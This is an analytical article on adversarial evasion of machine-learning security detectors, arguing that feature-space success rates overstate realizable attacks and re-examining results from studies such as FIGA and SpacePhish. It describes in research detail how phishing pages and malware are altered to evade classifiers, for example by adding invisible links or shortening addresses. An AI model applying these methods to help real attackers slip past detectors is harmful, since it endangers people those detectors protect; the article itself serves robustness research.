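# How Much Feature-Space Evasion Results Overstate Realizable Attack Success

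## What a feature-space success rate measures, and what a real attack must add

Machine-learning detectors classify programs, network connections and web pages as harmful or harmless. Software first describes each object as a list of numbers, and a trained classifier uses that list to label it. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters a harmful object so that the classifier labels it harmless. Researchers have staged such attacks for more than a decade to test how robust detectors are. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked samples that the detector misclassifies.

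Most evasion methods came from image recognition, where a slight change to the pixels can make a classifier label a Persian cat a lionfish. An image is almost the same thing as its pixel values, so changing them changes the picture. This isn't true of the numbers that describe programs, connections or web pages. A researcher can edit those numbers, feed them to the classifier and count a success even when no program with those numbers exists and nobody knows how to write one. Many published success rates come from this procedure. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) noted that only about 40 of the 1,600 or more papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years dealt with malware, and that many of those 40 only changed the numbers.

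A 96% success rate in such a study could mean that nearly all real programs would get past the detector, or that none would. Most of the definitions needed to say anything more precise come from Pierazzi and colleagues. Later studies of malware and network traffic have largely adopted their formal account.

### From an object to a list of numbers

The list of numbers is called a feature vector, and the procedure that computes it is called a feature mapping. The mapping $\varphi$ takes an object $z$ (a file, a connection, a page) and returns a vector $x = \varphi(z)$ of $n$ numbers. Drebin, an Android malware detector that many of these studies attack, uses a long list of ones and zeros, each recording whether an app contains a particular component such as a permission or a web address. A network intrusion detector might use the number of packets in a connection, their average size and the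 total number of bytes.

It is easy to compute a feature vector from a connection but hard to construct a connection from a feature vector. With those three traffic features, a connection of 10 packets averaging 100 bytes has 1,000 bytes in total. Many different connections share that vector, because the average discards the sizes and order of the individual packets. Other vectors match no connection at all, since 10 packets averaging 100 bytes cannot total 5,000 bytes. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware, attributes the difficulty to the information lost in feature extraction, which means the vector no longer determines the program.

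An attacker could work around this if the mapping were differentiable, meaning that small changes in the object produced small, calculable changes in the numbers. Attackers use this property against image classifiers by computing the gradient, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and shifting the pixels the opposite way. The mapping for software is rarely differentiable, because an app either has a permission or lacks it. An attacker may therefore know which numbers to change and still have to search, by trial or by approximation, for program edits that change them. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds that the mapping for images is more or less fixed, while Windows detectors may use raw bytes, file headers, records of system calls or graphs of the program's structure, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

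### Two optimisation problems

Let $t$ be the class that the attacker wants the detector to output, which in malware detection is "benign", and let $h_i(x)$ be the classifier's score for class $i$. Pierazzi and colleagues measure the attacker's progress with

$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x),$$

which falls below zero once the wanted class has the highest score. An attacker who wants a margin of safety can ask for $f_t(x) < -\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the desired confidence.

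A feature-space attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the vector:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} f_t(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \models \Omega.$$

$\Omega$ is the set of feature-space constraints, which limit how a vector may change, and $\delta \models \Omega$ means that the change $\delta$ obeys them. A typical constraint for software lets an attack add features but not remove them, because deleting code might break the program. Such constraints are meant to reflect what real objects permit, but the solution to the problem is still a vector.

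A realizable attack, which Pierazzi and colleagues call a problem-space attack, looks instead for a sequence of transformations $\mathbf{T}$ of the object itself:

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{T} \in \mathcal{T}} f_t(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) = f_t(x + \delta^* + \eta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transformations available to the attacker. Unlike in the first formula, the constraints, $\Gamma$, apply to the object, and the resulting vector has an extra term, $\eta$.

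The problem-space constraints $\Gamma$ come in four kinds. The attacker can use only certain transformations. The altered object must preserve the semantics of the original, which Pierazzi and colleagues define as passing an agreed suite of tests, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. It must be plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must also survive preprocessing, the routine cleaning done before classification. Their examples come mostly from images and software, but the same constraints apply in other domains. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), on intrusion detection in industrial networks, lists the same four constraints and counts several network attacks as problem-space attacks. It also describes an attack by Tan and colleagues built around the fact that an attacker can modify only outbound packets. For web pages, *PhishLang* (2024)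 concentrates on changes to a phishing page's source code that keep its layout. The table gives one example for each combination.

| Constraint | Malware | Network traffic | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can add code but not remove it | The attacker can alter outbound packets but not the replies | The attacker can edit the page's source but not the age of its domain name |
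| Preserved semantics | The program makes the same system calls as before | The flood of requests still overloads its target | The form still sends the visitor's password to the attacker |
| Plausibility | Added code resembles code from ordinary apps | Volumes and timing suit the service in question | The page still looks like the site it imitates |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives removal of dead code | The change survives a gateway that reassembles packets | The change survives a parser that strips comments and hidden elements |

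The extra term $\eta$ is the side-effect feature vector. For example, an attacker may want an app to contain a certain system call because the classifier associates it with benign software. The call needs valid parameters, the parameters need other code to construct them, and that code may need libraries. Each of these can add further, unintended features. Pierazzi and colleagues stress that side-effect features follow no particular direction of the gradient, so they can raise or lower the classifier's score. The same code can also produce different side effects in different host programs.

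### Side effects in a small example

Consider a detector that adds up the weights of the features present in a sample and flags any total above 0. A malicious sample scores +1.0. An attacker finds two absent features with weights of −0.8 and −0.5 and adds both to the vector, which now scores

$$1.0 - 0.8 - 0.5 = -0.3.$$

A feature-space study counts a vector that scores −0.3 as a success, but building the real object switches on another feature. If that feature has a weight of +0.4, the object scores +0.1 and the detector flags it. If the weight is −0.4, the object scores −0.7 and evades by a wider margin than the vector did. The study reports a success in both cases, and readers can't tell from the vector alone which one applies.

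*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case with a linear model of three features and an attacker who may make one change. Hiding the second feature leaves the score unchanged because it also introduces the third feature, whose positive weight cancels the reduction. The other available change lowers the score by 0.5, even though it looks weaker than hiding the second feature when each is considered in isolation.

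Scano and colleagues use the example to dispute Pierazzi and colleagues' claim that, in domains like software, an attacker generally cannot compute the impact of side effects in advance. They tabulate the effects beforehand, with one column per available change and one row per feature, showing whether each change adds the feature, hides it or leaves it alone. For Drebin, they report, simple string matching is enough to fill in the table, which makes sense because Drebin's features are largely the names of components. With the table, the attacker can choose changes by their net effect instead of picking $\delta$ first and discovering $\eta$ later. For feature mappings that permit only a rough table, they try changes one at a time and discard those that do not help. The unpredictability of side effects therefore seems to depend more on the particular combination of detector and transformation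 than on software in general.

### What the theorems establish

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when a realizable attack exists. The first is a necessary condition. A transformation sequence can make the detector misclassify $z$ only if a feature-space attack on $x$ succeeds under the constraints $\Omega$. If such a sequence exists, all the feature changes it causes, intended or not, add up to a single vector $\delta^\dagger$. The sequence obeys $\Gamma$, which is at least as strict as $\Omega$, so $\delta^\dagger$ obeys $\Omega$ too and is itself a successful feature-space attack.

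Feature-space experiments are therefore useful as a screening step. If a thorough search finds no evading vector, researchers don't need to spend weeks rebuilding programs. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of phishing detectors, also argues that feature-space changes are useful, although it calls evaluations that rely on them questionable.

The theorem depends on $\Omega$ being a looser set of rules than $\Gamma$. This is true by definition, because $\Omega$ is supposed to follow from $\Gamma$, but in a published experiment the researcher picks $\Omega$ and may make it too tight. In an early Android study that Pierazzi and colleagues discuss, Grosse and colleagues let the attack change at most 20 features. A real attacker has no such limit, so a detector that catches apps with 20 changed features may still miss a real app with 60. An add-only rule is also too tight wherever an attacker can hide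 or rename components without breaking the program.

The second theorem gives a very demanding sufficient condition. A realizable attack exists if a feature-space attack exists and if, for every change $\delta$ that $\Omega$ allows, the attacker knows transformations that obey $\Gamma$ and produce exactly $x + \delta$. The attacker must therefore be able to make every allowed change without side effects. Images come close to meeting this condition, since an attacker can set each pixel separately. One matching transformation would be enough for an attack to exist, but Pierazzi and colleagues require one for every allowed change because an attacker might never discover the one that matters. A corollary relaxes the condition by letting the attacker search only the features for which it holds.

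Most security detectors fall between the two theorems, where evading vectors exist but real attacks may or may not. *Phantomware* (2026) describes the worst case for the attacker, in which the detector flags every variant of a malware sample that still performs its malicious function. No search method can then find a working variant that evades detection. The argument shows only that this case is possible and doesn't indicate how often it happens.

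If a feature-space attack reaches the lowest score that $\Omega$ permits (a maximum-confidence attack), the real object cannot score lower and will often score higher, because its own vector was already among the attack's options. In the small example, suppose $\Omega$ allows the third feature. If that feature's weight is −0.4, the attack adds it and reaches −0.7, which the real object can equal but not beat. If the weight is +0.4, the attack leaves the feature out and reaches −0.3, but the real object gains it as a side effect and rises back to +0.1. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the boundary carries no such guarantee, so side effects may lower or raise the real object's score.

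A side effect can reduce an attack's margin without making it fail. A vector at −3.0 that picks up a side effect of +0.4 still scores −2.6 and evades detection. So if two feature-space studies both report 96% success, the result from the study that pushed its vectors far past the boundary is somewhat stronger evidence that real attacks would succeed than the result from one that stopped at −0.01.

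The theorems establish that a feature-space success rate is an upper limit on the realizable rate if the study's $\Omega$ contains everything a real attacker can do, its search finds an evading vector whenever one exists, and both rates count the same samples. If any of these conditions fails, the realizable rate can be higher. This is weaker than the claim in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* that the formal account explains why feature-space success rates "systematically overestimate" realizable ones. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) makes the more careful claim that unconstrained feature-space changes "can overstate" the practical risk. Measurements are needed to determine how often they do and by how much.

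### Valid, evasive, functional

Researchers often respond to the objection about impossible vectors by adding rules to $\Omega$. A vector counts as valid if it breaks none of a study's stated rules, and the number of rules varies widely between studies. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which covers phishing addresses and network traffic, changes each feature independently and notes that this can violate dependencies between them. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves attack traffic toward the average benign connection, then corrects impossible values such as negative byte counts or fractions of a packet. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) expresses rules as general inequalities that can bound one feature or relate several, for instance $x_i / x_j \le x_k$.

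*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that repairing the altered vectors to obey protocol rules cut evasion success by 12.2 percentage points for a one-step gradient attack and by 15.8 points for an iterative one, averaged over four datasets at one attack strength. The vectors were repaired after the attack had finished optimising, so success might fall less for an attacker who followed the rules from the start.

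A valid feature vector may still describe traffic that a real attacker could not produce, and the *Stress Test* notes this limit in its own corrections. The earlier vector of 10 packets, an average of 100 bytes and a total of 1,000 is arithmetically consistent, but if five of those packets are the victim's replies, the attacker cannot directly control their size. Consistency rules do not capture this, so *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples* distinguishes the features of a connection that an attacker at the sending end can change directly from those the attacker can influence only indirectly and those the attacker cannot affect.

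Evasion needs its own check on the finished object. Ling and colleagues describe a vector that the detector labels benign while the corresponding Windows file still gets flagged. A file with exactly that vector would receive the same label, so the case makes sense if the file is the closest one anybody managed to build and its vector is slightly off target ($\eta \neq 0$ in the notation above). Running the feature mapping and the detector again on the real file, and counting only that result, fixes the problem.

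Function is harder to define. For Windows malware, Ling and colleagues require that the file follow the format, execute, and still do the malicious thing it did before. A file that meets only the first two requirements is harmless, so a detector that labels it harmless is correct. Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics relative to a suite of tests, so "still works" means only that the malware passed whichever tests the researchers ran, and those tests vary a great deal. Scano and colleagues distinguish smoke tests, which check that an altered Android app can be repackaged and installed, from runtime tests, which execute it. A weak runtime test confirms only that the app launches without crashing. The strictest one they use compares the system calls of the original and altered apps during the same sequence of interactions. The difference matters because malicious code often runs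 in the background, where a tester who looks only at the screen would not notice that it had stopped.

They call the share of altered apps that pass such a test the functional rate. The equivalent for traffic would be the share of altered attacks that still reach their goal, and for phishing the share of altered pages that still collect passwords.

### Which samples the rate counts

Two studies can run identical tests, get the same results, and still report very different rates. Suppose a detector catches 100 malicious samples. A feature-space attack finds an evading vector for 96 of them, and the researchers build real objects for 70. The detector misses 60 of those 70, and 45 of those 60 still work.

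| What the study counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evading vectors, out of all samples | 96 / 100 | 96% |
| Objects that evade and work, out of all samples | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Objects that evade and work, out of those built | 45 / 70 | 64% |
| Objects that evade, out of those built, with function untested | 60 / 70 | 86% |

A reader who compares 96% with 86% will conclude that the success rate falls only slightly when an attack moves from vectors to real objects, but one who compares 96% with 45% will conclude that it falls by more than half.

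Such choices are common and sometimes reasonable. Pierazzi and colleagues attack only malware that the detector had caught, since counting samples it already misses would inflate the result. They also exclude apps on which their code-transplanting tool crashed. The tool ran without errors in 73.3% to 89.5% of cases, depending on the configuration, and their 100% success rate applies only to those cases. They argue that the crashes came from bugs in a research prototype and don't reveal a limit on the attack itself. That is a fair defence if the question is whether such attacks are possible, but the lower figures are the relevant ones for estimating what an attacker with this tool would achieve.

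Testing thoroughly whether altered apps still function is slow, so Scano and colleagues run their strictest test on random subsets of 50 altered apps. They then estimate a corrected success rate by multiplying the raw rate by the functional rate. This works if the apps in the subset break about as often as the apps that evade. The corrected rate also has the same denominator as the raw rate. In the example, 75% of the evading objects still work, so a raw rate of 86% gives a corrected rate of 64%. That 86% leaves out the 30 samples that nobody could build, and including them in the denominator lowers the corrected rate to 45%.

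## Phishing features turned back into web pages

A phishing page is easier to rebuild than a program because most of it is text that its owner can edit freely. This makes phishing a good domain for comparing feature-space and realizable attacks directly. The first version of *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (FIGA), published in 2021, reported results only for feature vectors. A later version compared attacks on feature vectors with attacks on real pages, a problem that *SpacePhish* also addresses. FIGA evaded almost all detection on feature vectors, but its average success rate fell to 13.05% when the changes were written into real pages and the features were extracted again.

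### How the attack chooses its changes

The main dataset describes each web page with 52 features, 22 from its HTML (such as the number of links, images and forms) and 30 from its address (such as its length and number of digits). FIGA's developers also tested the attack on three other phishing datasets and one financial dataset, but only as feature vectors, because the other phishing datasets contain no page source. On each dataset they attacked six models: logistic regression, two neural networks, a decision tree, and two models that combine many trees (random forest and XGBoost).

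An attacker using FIGA must know which features the detector uses and their average values for phishing and legitimate pages, but needs no knowledge of the model. FIGA's developers computed these averages from the detector's full training data. The attack first ranks the features by importance. The developers tried five ranking methods, including information gain, which measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. FIGA then determines whether each feature must go up or down to move towards the legitimate average. For example, it lowers the address length and raises the link count, because phishing pages have longer addresses and fewer links on average.

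Two parameters set the strength of the attack. The first, $n$, is the number of features to change, starting from the top of the ranking. The second, $\epsilon$, sets the total size of the change as a fraction of the sum of the page's feature values. After rescaling every feature to lie between 0 and 1, FIGA replaces each chosen feature $x_i$ with

$$x_i' = \mathrm{clip}\left(x_i + d_i \, \frac{\epsilon}{n} \sum_j x_j\right),$$

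where $d_i$ is +1 or −1 according to the feature's direction and clip cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Whole-number features are then rounded back towards their original values.

Suppose a page's rescaled features add up to 10. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, each chosen feature moves by 1, its entire range. With $\epsilon = 4$ and $n = 20$, each would move by 2, so all 20 end up at the most extreme value in the training data. The developers searched values of $\epsilon$ up to 4.0 and every $n$ from 1 to 52, and reported the best result for each model. They chose the upper limit on $\epsilon$ partly because legitimate pages in their data are about 2.7 times the size of phishing pages, so a phishing page has to grow a good deal to imitate one.

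Clipping keeps each feature within its observed range but ignores the relations between features, so the attack could shorten an address to 20 characters while leaving 30 vowels in it. The developers acknowledged this and used the vector experiments partly as a low-effort screening step before building pages.

### Vectors and pages compared

The developers built real pages with a program that added invisible HTML elements to the phishing page's source, without changing the address or removing anything. They then ran the original feature extraction on the finished page and passed the extracted features to the detectors. The table gives both sets of results for the main dataset. Recall is the percentage of phishing pages that the detector catches.

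| Model | Recall before and after, vectors | Success, vectors | Recall before and after, pages | Success, pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.6 → 0.0 | 100% | 87.4 → 86.2 | 1.36% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (neural network) | 96.6 → 0.0 | 100% | 97.7 → 85.3 | 12.69% |
| FastAI tabular model (neural network) | 91.7 → 0.0 | 100% | 94.5 → 74.6 | 21.09% |
| Decision tree | 96.1 → 1.3 | 98.7% | 94.7 → 72.0 | 24.0% |
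| Random forest | 97.5 → 3.7 | 96.2% | 97.7 → 87.2 | 10.72% |
| XGBoost | 97.0 → 0.4 | 99.5% | 98.6 → 90.2 | 8.49% |

The average success rate is about 99.1% for feature vectors and 13.05% for web pages, so the feature-space figure is more than seven times the realizable one. The developers' own summary compares 13.05% with an average of 94%, which is less fair because the 94% covers all five datasets, four of which were not used in the page experiment. The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the detailed results, since 29 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset exceed it and the average of all 30 is about 99.5%.

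Even within the main dataset, all six models' recall before the attack differs between the two experiments, so the developers either retrained the models or used different test pages. The differences are at most 3.2 percentage points, far too small to explain an 86-point gap.

Besides overstating the danger, the vector results ranked the models differently from the real pages. On vectors, logistic regression was the easiest to defeat. Attacks against it always succeeded at $\epsilon = 0.246$, while all three tree models needed the maximum of 4.0. Success against the single decision tree reached 90% only once $\epsilon$ exceeded 3. On pages, the decision tree did worst of the six models, and the attacks barely affected logistic regression. Attack success averaged 14.4% against the three tree models and 11.7% against the other three. A defender who used the vector results to choose a model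 would have picked trees for a robustness advantage that the real pages do not show.

### What the 13.05% counts

FIGA's developers describe their success rate as the percentage of altered samples that evade the model, but they calculate something else, the relative fall in recall:

$$\text{success} = \frac{R - R'}{R},$$

where $R$ is recall before the attack and $R'$ is recall after it. Take 1,000 phishing pages and the decision tree from the page experiment. It catches 947 of them before the attack and 720 afterwards, so the formula gives 227/947, or 24.0%. Simply counting the altered pages that evade gives 280/1,000, or 28.0%, because the tree had already missed 53.

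A third possible figure is the share of the 947 caught pages that evade detection after the attack, which is how Pierazzi and colleagues count. Recall alone isn't enough to calculate it, because the changes may also expose pages that the tree used to miss. If they exposed 10 of those 53 pages, 237 of the 947 caught pages must have evaded detection, a rate of 25.0%. The formula measures only the net effect, so it can understate this rate but never overstate it. The developers kept the already-missed pages in the test in case the changes made some of them easier to detect.

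The choice of measure matters most for logistic regression. It misses 13.8% of phishing pages after the attack, a rate similar to those of the other classifiers, but it already missed 12.6% before the attack. The reported 1.36% better describes the attack's effect.

Someone running phishing sites in bulk might care more about the share of pages that get through. Averaged over the six models, that share rises from 4.9% to 17.4%. Against XGBoost it rises sevenfold, from 1.4% to 9.8%, which appears in the table as a success rate of only 8.49%. The feature-space result still enormously overstates the attack's success, but when a detector is accurate, even a low success rate can mean many times more missed pages.

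None of these figures comes from a full test of whether the altered pages still worked. The developers opened 100 of them in a browser to confirm that they loaded and looked identical to the originals, but do not report checking that a visitor's password still reached the attacker. Invisible additions probably leave a form working, but some of them raised the counts of forms, scripts and redirects, so a test would have been worthwhile. A detector that discards hidden elements before computing its features would also undo much of the attack.

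### Possible causes of the drop

The biggest visible difference between the two experiments is how many features the attack could change. It could change all 52 on vectors but only eight on pages.

Most of that reduction comes from leaving the address unchanged, which excludes 30 features. The rule against removing anything from the page had little effect, because FIGA's changes would increase 21 of the 22 HTML features and decrease only one, the number of password fields. The rule would matter more for the address, where most features had to decrease, but the developers had already excluded the address. They expected a motivated attacker to change the address and to remove parts of the page too.

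Many of the remaining HTML features are binary. For example, a page either has a title or it doesn't, and adding a second title doesn't change the feature. An attack that works by adding elements to a page therefore gains little from these features. The developers also dropped the word count, because applying FIGA's changes to it produced pages gigabytes in size. They say that eight features were left, although their published list has ten, including the word count. Of the ten features ranked highest by information gain, at most four remained available: the numbers of links, scripts, images and metadata tags.

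Side-effect features are another possible explanation. For example, adding images to a page also adds text. The extra text might help the attack, since legitimate pages have more words, but the developers note that side effects can also make a page look less like a legitimate one. They extracted the features again from each finished page, so the 13.05% already includes these effects, whether they helped or hurt the attack.

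Separating the two causes would require the success rate, $r$, of a feature-space attack limited to the same eight features. The restriction on features would then account for $99.1 - r$ percentage points of the drop, and the move from vectors to pages for the remaining $r - 13.05$. The restriction would explain almost the whole drop if $r$ were 15%, but only about 9 points of it if $r$ were 90%.

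The developers did run such an attack, searching the eight features with $\epsilon$ up to 8.0 and $n$ from 1 to 8. They used the best settings to build the pages but published results only for the finished pages. Reporting $r$ as well would have been the most informative addition.

Another of their results gives some reason to doubt that the shorter list explains everything. On vectors, changing a single feature was enough for 100% success against logistic regression and both neural networks. That feature may have been the number of links, which has the highest information gain, and links are easy to add to a page. If it was, the shorter list cannot explain why logistic regression fell by only 1.36% on real pages, and side effects become the more likely explanation. But the single-feature result takes the best of the five ranking methods, and a different method may have put an address feature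 first.

The attack's search procedure is also weak. FIGA makes one change in a fixed set of directions and never adjusts it in response to the detector. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) reports much larger effects from an attack that also edits only HTML but queries the detector repeatedly. After 11 queries, average detection was below 50% for every detector tested except a random forest using both HTML and address features, which still detected 53%. Within 30 queries, detection had collapsed for all of them. The two sets of figures can't be subtracted from one another because the data, detectors and measures differ (*Raze to the Ground* measures detection at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate pages). Even so, the larger effects make it hard to argue that leaving the address alone limits an attacker to something like 13%. FIGA's developers expected better engineering to improve their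 result considerably.

The 86-point gap is therefore a fair measure of how far FIGA's vector results overstated its performance on pages, but a much weaker measure of how well phishing detectors resist a capable attacker.

### Putting a price on each change

FIGA's feature-space experiment treats changing a domain's age and adding a link as the same kind of operation if both are features. A March 2026 study of phishing detectors tries to correct this by giving each feature edit a score meant to reflect the time and effort it takes. Scores are lowest for changes to the surface of the page, higher for changes involving the domain, and highest for changes to the underlying infrastructure. They are not measured in dollars or any other unit.

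The data are the UCI Phishing Websites benchmark, a collection of 11,055 samples with 30 features each. Every feature takes one of three values: −1 for suspicious, 0 for uncertain or +1 for legitimate. The attacker can only move features upwards, towards legitimate. For each phishing sample that a detector catches, the study finds the cheapest permitted set of edits that makes the detector call it legitimate:

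$$\mathrm{MEC}(x) = \min_{x'} \; \{\, c(x, x') : h(x') = \text{legitimate} \,\},$$

where $c(x, x')$ is the total cost of the edits that turn $x$ into $x'$. MEC stands for minimal evasion cost. If no affordable set of edits works within a budget of 18, the study counts the sample as infeasible.

When the detector uses all 30 features, the median MEC is 2 for each of the four models: logistic regression, random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost. Evasion is feasible for every sample. In the three tested cases, an attacker with a budget of 4 can edit the feature vectors of all but 2% or 3% of the detected samples so that they are classified as legitimate. Between 82% and 96% of the minimal evasions rely on each model's three most-edited features. For gradient-boosted trees, these features are where the page's links point, the state of its security certificate, and where its form sends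 data.

The median of 2 depends on the costs assigned to edits. When the researchers doubled the cost of surface changes, the median rose to 4, and when they quadrupled it, the median rose to 8. All four models still had the same median despite differences in accuracy, so switching to a more accurate model didn't help. The researchers also prove that if enough detected samples can evade through one edit at the lowest available cost, the corresponding quantile of MEC cannot exceed that cost. This follows almost directly from the definition of a quantile, so the empirical result is more useful.

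Restricting the detector to features that are harder to change helped somewhat. The researchers trained it on eight features, mostly related to infrastructure, and used a stricter set of costs that rules out some changes. With both changes, 17% to 19% of samples became infeasible for the three tree-based models, but the figure stayed at 0% for logistic regression. It was also 0% for every model trained on the full set of features, even with strict costs. The gain therefore came from combining fewer features, strict costs and a tree-based model. Accuracy also fell, from 96.5% to 90.4% for XGBoost and by five percentage points or more for the other two tree-based models.

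The certificate feature explains most of this. If it starts at −1 or 0, the attacker can easily raise it and usually evade. If it is already at +1, it can't be raised further, and some samples have no other feasible route. Among samples that can still evade, the median MEC stays at 2. The median is still 2 when the infeasible samples, 18% of the total, are included with an infinite MEC. It then falls at about the 61st percentile of the feasible samples, where the study's quartiles put the MEC at 2.

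All of these results concern vectors. The benchmark contains encoded features without the pages behind them, and the researchers built no pages. "Feasible" means only that some edit allowed by the cost model succeeds, and "infeasible" that none does. The 0% infeasible figure for the full feature set is therefore a feature-space result, like FIGA's 99.1%, although it also takes the cost model into account.

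The researchers call their analysis a conservative bound on what attackers can do, because it forbids adding misleading content that might lower the cost of evasion. That argument holds if attackers can make each edit separately and at its assigned cost. But changing a real site's certificate may require moving the site to a different domain, which could also alter the domain's age and several other features. Some of those features might become more suspicious, which the cost model does not allow for. The true cost of evasion could then be higher than 2, and researchers would have to rebuild the page to find out.

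## Phishing pages altered at three points of the detection process

The FIGA experiment could not separate the effect of having to build a real page from the effect of having fewer features to change. *SpacePhish* partly addresses this by altering phishing pages at three points: on the website itself, while the detector computes the features, and just before the features enter the model. Simple changes to the website usually reduced detection far less than changes made inside the detector. But later attacks on the same kind of detector, which also altered only the page, reduced detection as much as any change made inside the detector.

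### What access each change requires

These detectors include a step between feature extraction and classification, in which they check the feature vector for corrupted values.

A website change needs no special access, because phishers control their own pages, but the attacker can't be sure that the detector will register the change, or that it will register only the intended one. A preprocessing change alters how the detector computes features, which requires write access to that part of the detector. The resulting feature vector must still pass the detector's checks. For example, a page with a 40-character address could be recorded as having a 20-character one. A model-input change overwrites the vector after the checks and requires deeper access to the detector. The recorded length could then be 0, which is impossible for a real address.

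In Pierazzi and colleagues' terms, only the website change is a problem-space attack. *SpacePhish* uses the other two changes to defend earlier feature-space studies. If an attacker can write directly to the feature vector, it doesn't matter whether any page could produce that vector. The paper's example is an attacker who has compromised a device that runs an open-source phishing detector. *SpacePhish* concludes that the supposed weaknesses of feature-space studies are not weaknesses, provided that the studies consider how hard it is to get inside access.

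This argument holds only for a different attacker, one who can overwrite the model's input. Such an attacker could probably overwrite the model's verdict too, and would then not need an adversarial vector. *SpacePhish* excludes changes to the verdict from its framework because they don't involve the model, but that distinction doesn't matter to an attacker. The paper also describes inside access as very unlikely in ordinary phishing. The evidence about phishers therefore comes from the website results, and the inside results are mainly useful for comparison.

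### Eighteen detectors and twelve attacks

The researchers needed datasets that include each page's source code and address. They used DeltaPhish, with 5,511 legitimate and 1,012 phishing pages, and a random sample of 2,000 pages of each kind from Zenodo, a much larger collection. On each dataset they trained three versions of a logistic regression, a random forest and a convolutional neural network (CNN), using 35 features of the address, 22 features of the HTML, or all 57. The restricted versions act as a defence, since a detector that ignores the address should be harder to fool by changing it.

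Most features are coarse scores between −1 (probably legitimate) and +1 (probably phishing). An address shorter than 53 characters scores −1 for length, and a longer one scores +1. A change that doesn't cross such a threshold leaves the feature's score the same.

There were four families of attack. Each had three variants, which targeted the address, the HTML or both.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Address variant | HTML variant |
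|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap website | The page and a rough idea of the features | Replaces the address with a short link | Adds 50 invisible links (DeltaPhish) or recodes existing links (Zenodo) |
| Informed website | The page and the detector's thresholds | The same | Adds or recodes only as many links as the threshold requires |
| Preprocessing | Write access to the feature computation | Sets 31 features to the values predicted for a short link | Sets 11 features to predicted values |
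| Model input | Write access to the model's input | Sets 27 features to "legitimate" | Sets 20 features to "legitimate" |

None of these attackers receives any feedback from the detector. Even those with inside access must guess which features the model cares about.

The researchers repeated the training 50 times with new random splits of the data, producing 900 models in total. They attacked 100 phishing pages per dataset, all of which the best detector had caught. *SpacePhish* describes choosing new pages for each repetition, while the later journal version describes a single set of 100 from one run. If the later description is right, the unaltered versions of most of these pages would have been in the training data of the other 49 runs, unless the researchers removed them. This overlap might make the detectors look more robust than they are.

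### Results at each point

Two years later, *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024) reported the detection rate for every combination of attack and detector. The table shows the rates for the six detectors that use all 57 features, against the attack variants that target both the address and the HTML. Each rate is the share of the 100 phishing pages that the detector caught, averaged over the 50 runs.

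| Detector | No attack | Cheap website | Informed website | Preprocessing | Model input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, CNN | 97% | 94% | 83% | 99% | 15% |
| Zenodo, random forest | 97% | 94% | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 98% | 32% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| DeltaPhish, CNN | 95% | 84% | 87% | 82% | 4% |
| DeltaPhish, random forest | 95% | 77% | 92% | 86% | 0% |
| DeltaPhish, logistic regression | 86% | 36% | 63% | 32% | 0% |
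| Average | 95% | 70% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The detectors still catch 70% of the phishing pages on average under the low-effort website attack, though a reader judging by the model-input attack alone would conclude that they are almost useless.

*SpacePhish* calls this a fair comparison because the attacks target the same groups of features. I would not call it fair if that means only the point of entry differs.

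The website attacker tries to change only two of the 57 features, the length of the address and the proportion of external objects on the page, while the model-input attacker overwrites 47. The 66-point gap between the two averages therefore reflects how many features each attacker tried to change as well as the point in the detection process where the changes were made.

The results in the preprocessing column should be read with caution because the published description gives identical settings for the address variant and the combined variant, but their results differ. On DeltaPhish, for example, logistic regression with HTML features caught 80% of pages under one and 45% under the other. At least one of the descriptions must be incomplete or wrong.

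### The 3–10% figure

*SpacePhish* summarises the effect of its realistic attacks as a statistically significant degradation of 3–10%. This range matches the drops it reports for random forests that use only HTML features (3% on Zenodo and 10% on DeltaPhish), but not the full range for the cheap attacks. In the table above, the cheap attack lowers detection by 3 to 66 percentage points, and both logistic regression detectors lose at least 50. The random forest on DeltaPhish goes from missing 5 pages in 100 to missing 23.

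The cheap attack had a statistically significant effect on five of the six detectors. The exception was the random forest on Zenodo that used all the features. The researchers compared detection with and without the attack using Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups without assuming that the groups have equal variance. The p-value was 0.221 for the random forest and 0.002 for the CNN, against a threshold of 0.05. The researchers concluded that the random forest is "immune" to the attack.

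That conclusion is too strong. Detection fell by the same 3 points for both models, but the random forest's results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.171 against 0.063 for the CNN. Ignoring the tiny variation in the results without an attack, the random forest's test statistic is about

$$t \approx \frac{0.97 - 0.94}{0.171 / \sqrt{50}} \approx 1.24,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.22. The corresponding 95% interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 8. The experiment failed to establish an effect on this detector, but it didn't rule out one as large as several of the others.

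The short links probably explain much of the variation. They give all 100 pages nearly the same address features, so a model is likely to catch either almost all of them or almost none. The random forest that used only address features on DeltaPhish caught 84% of the altered pages on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points. If every run had caught either all of the pages or none, the standard deviation would have been about 37 points.

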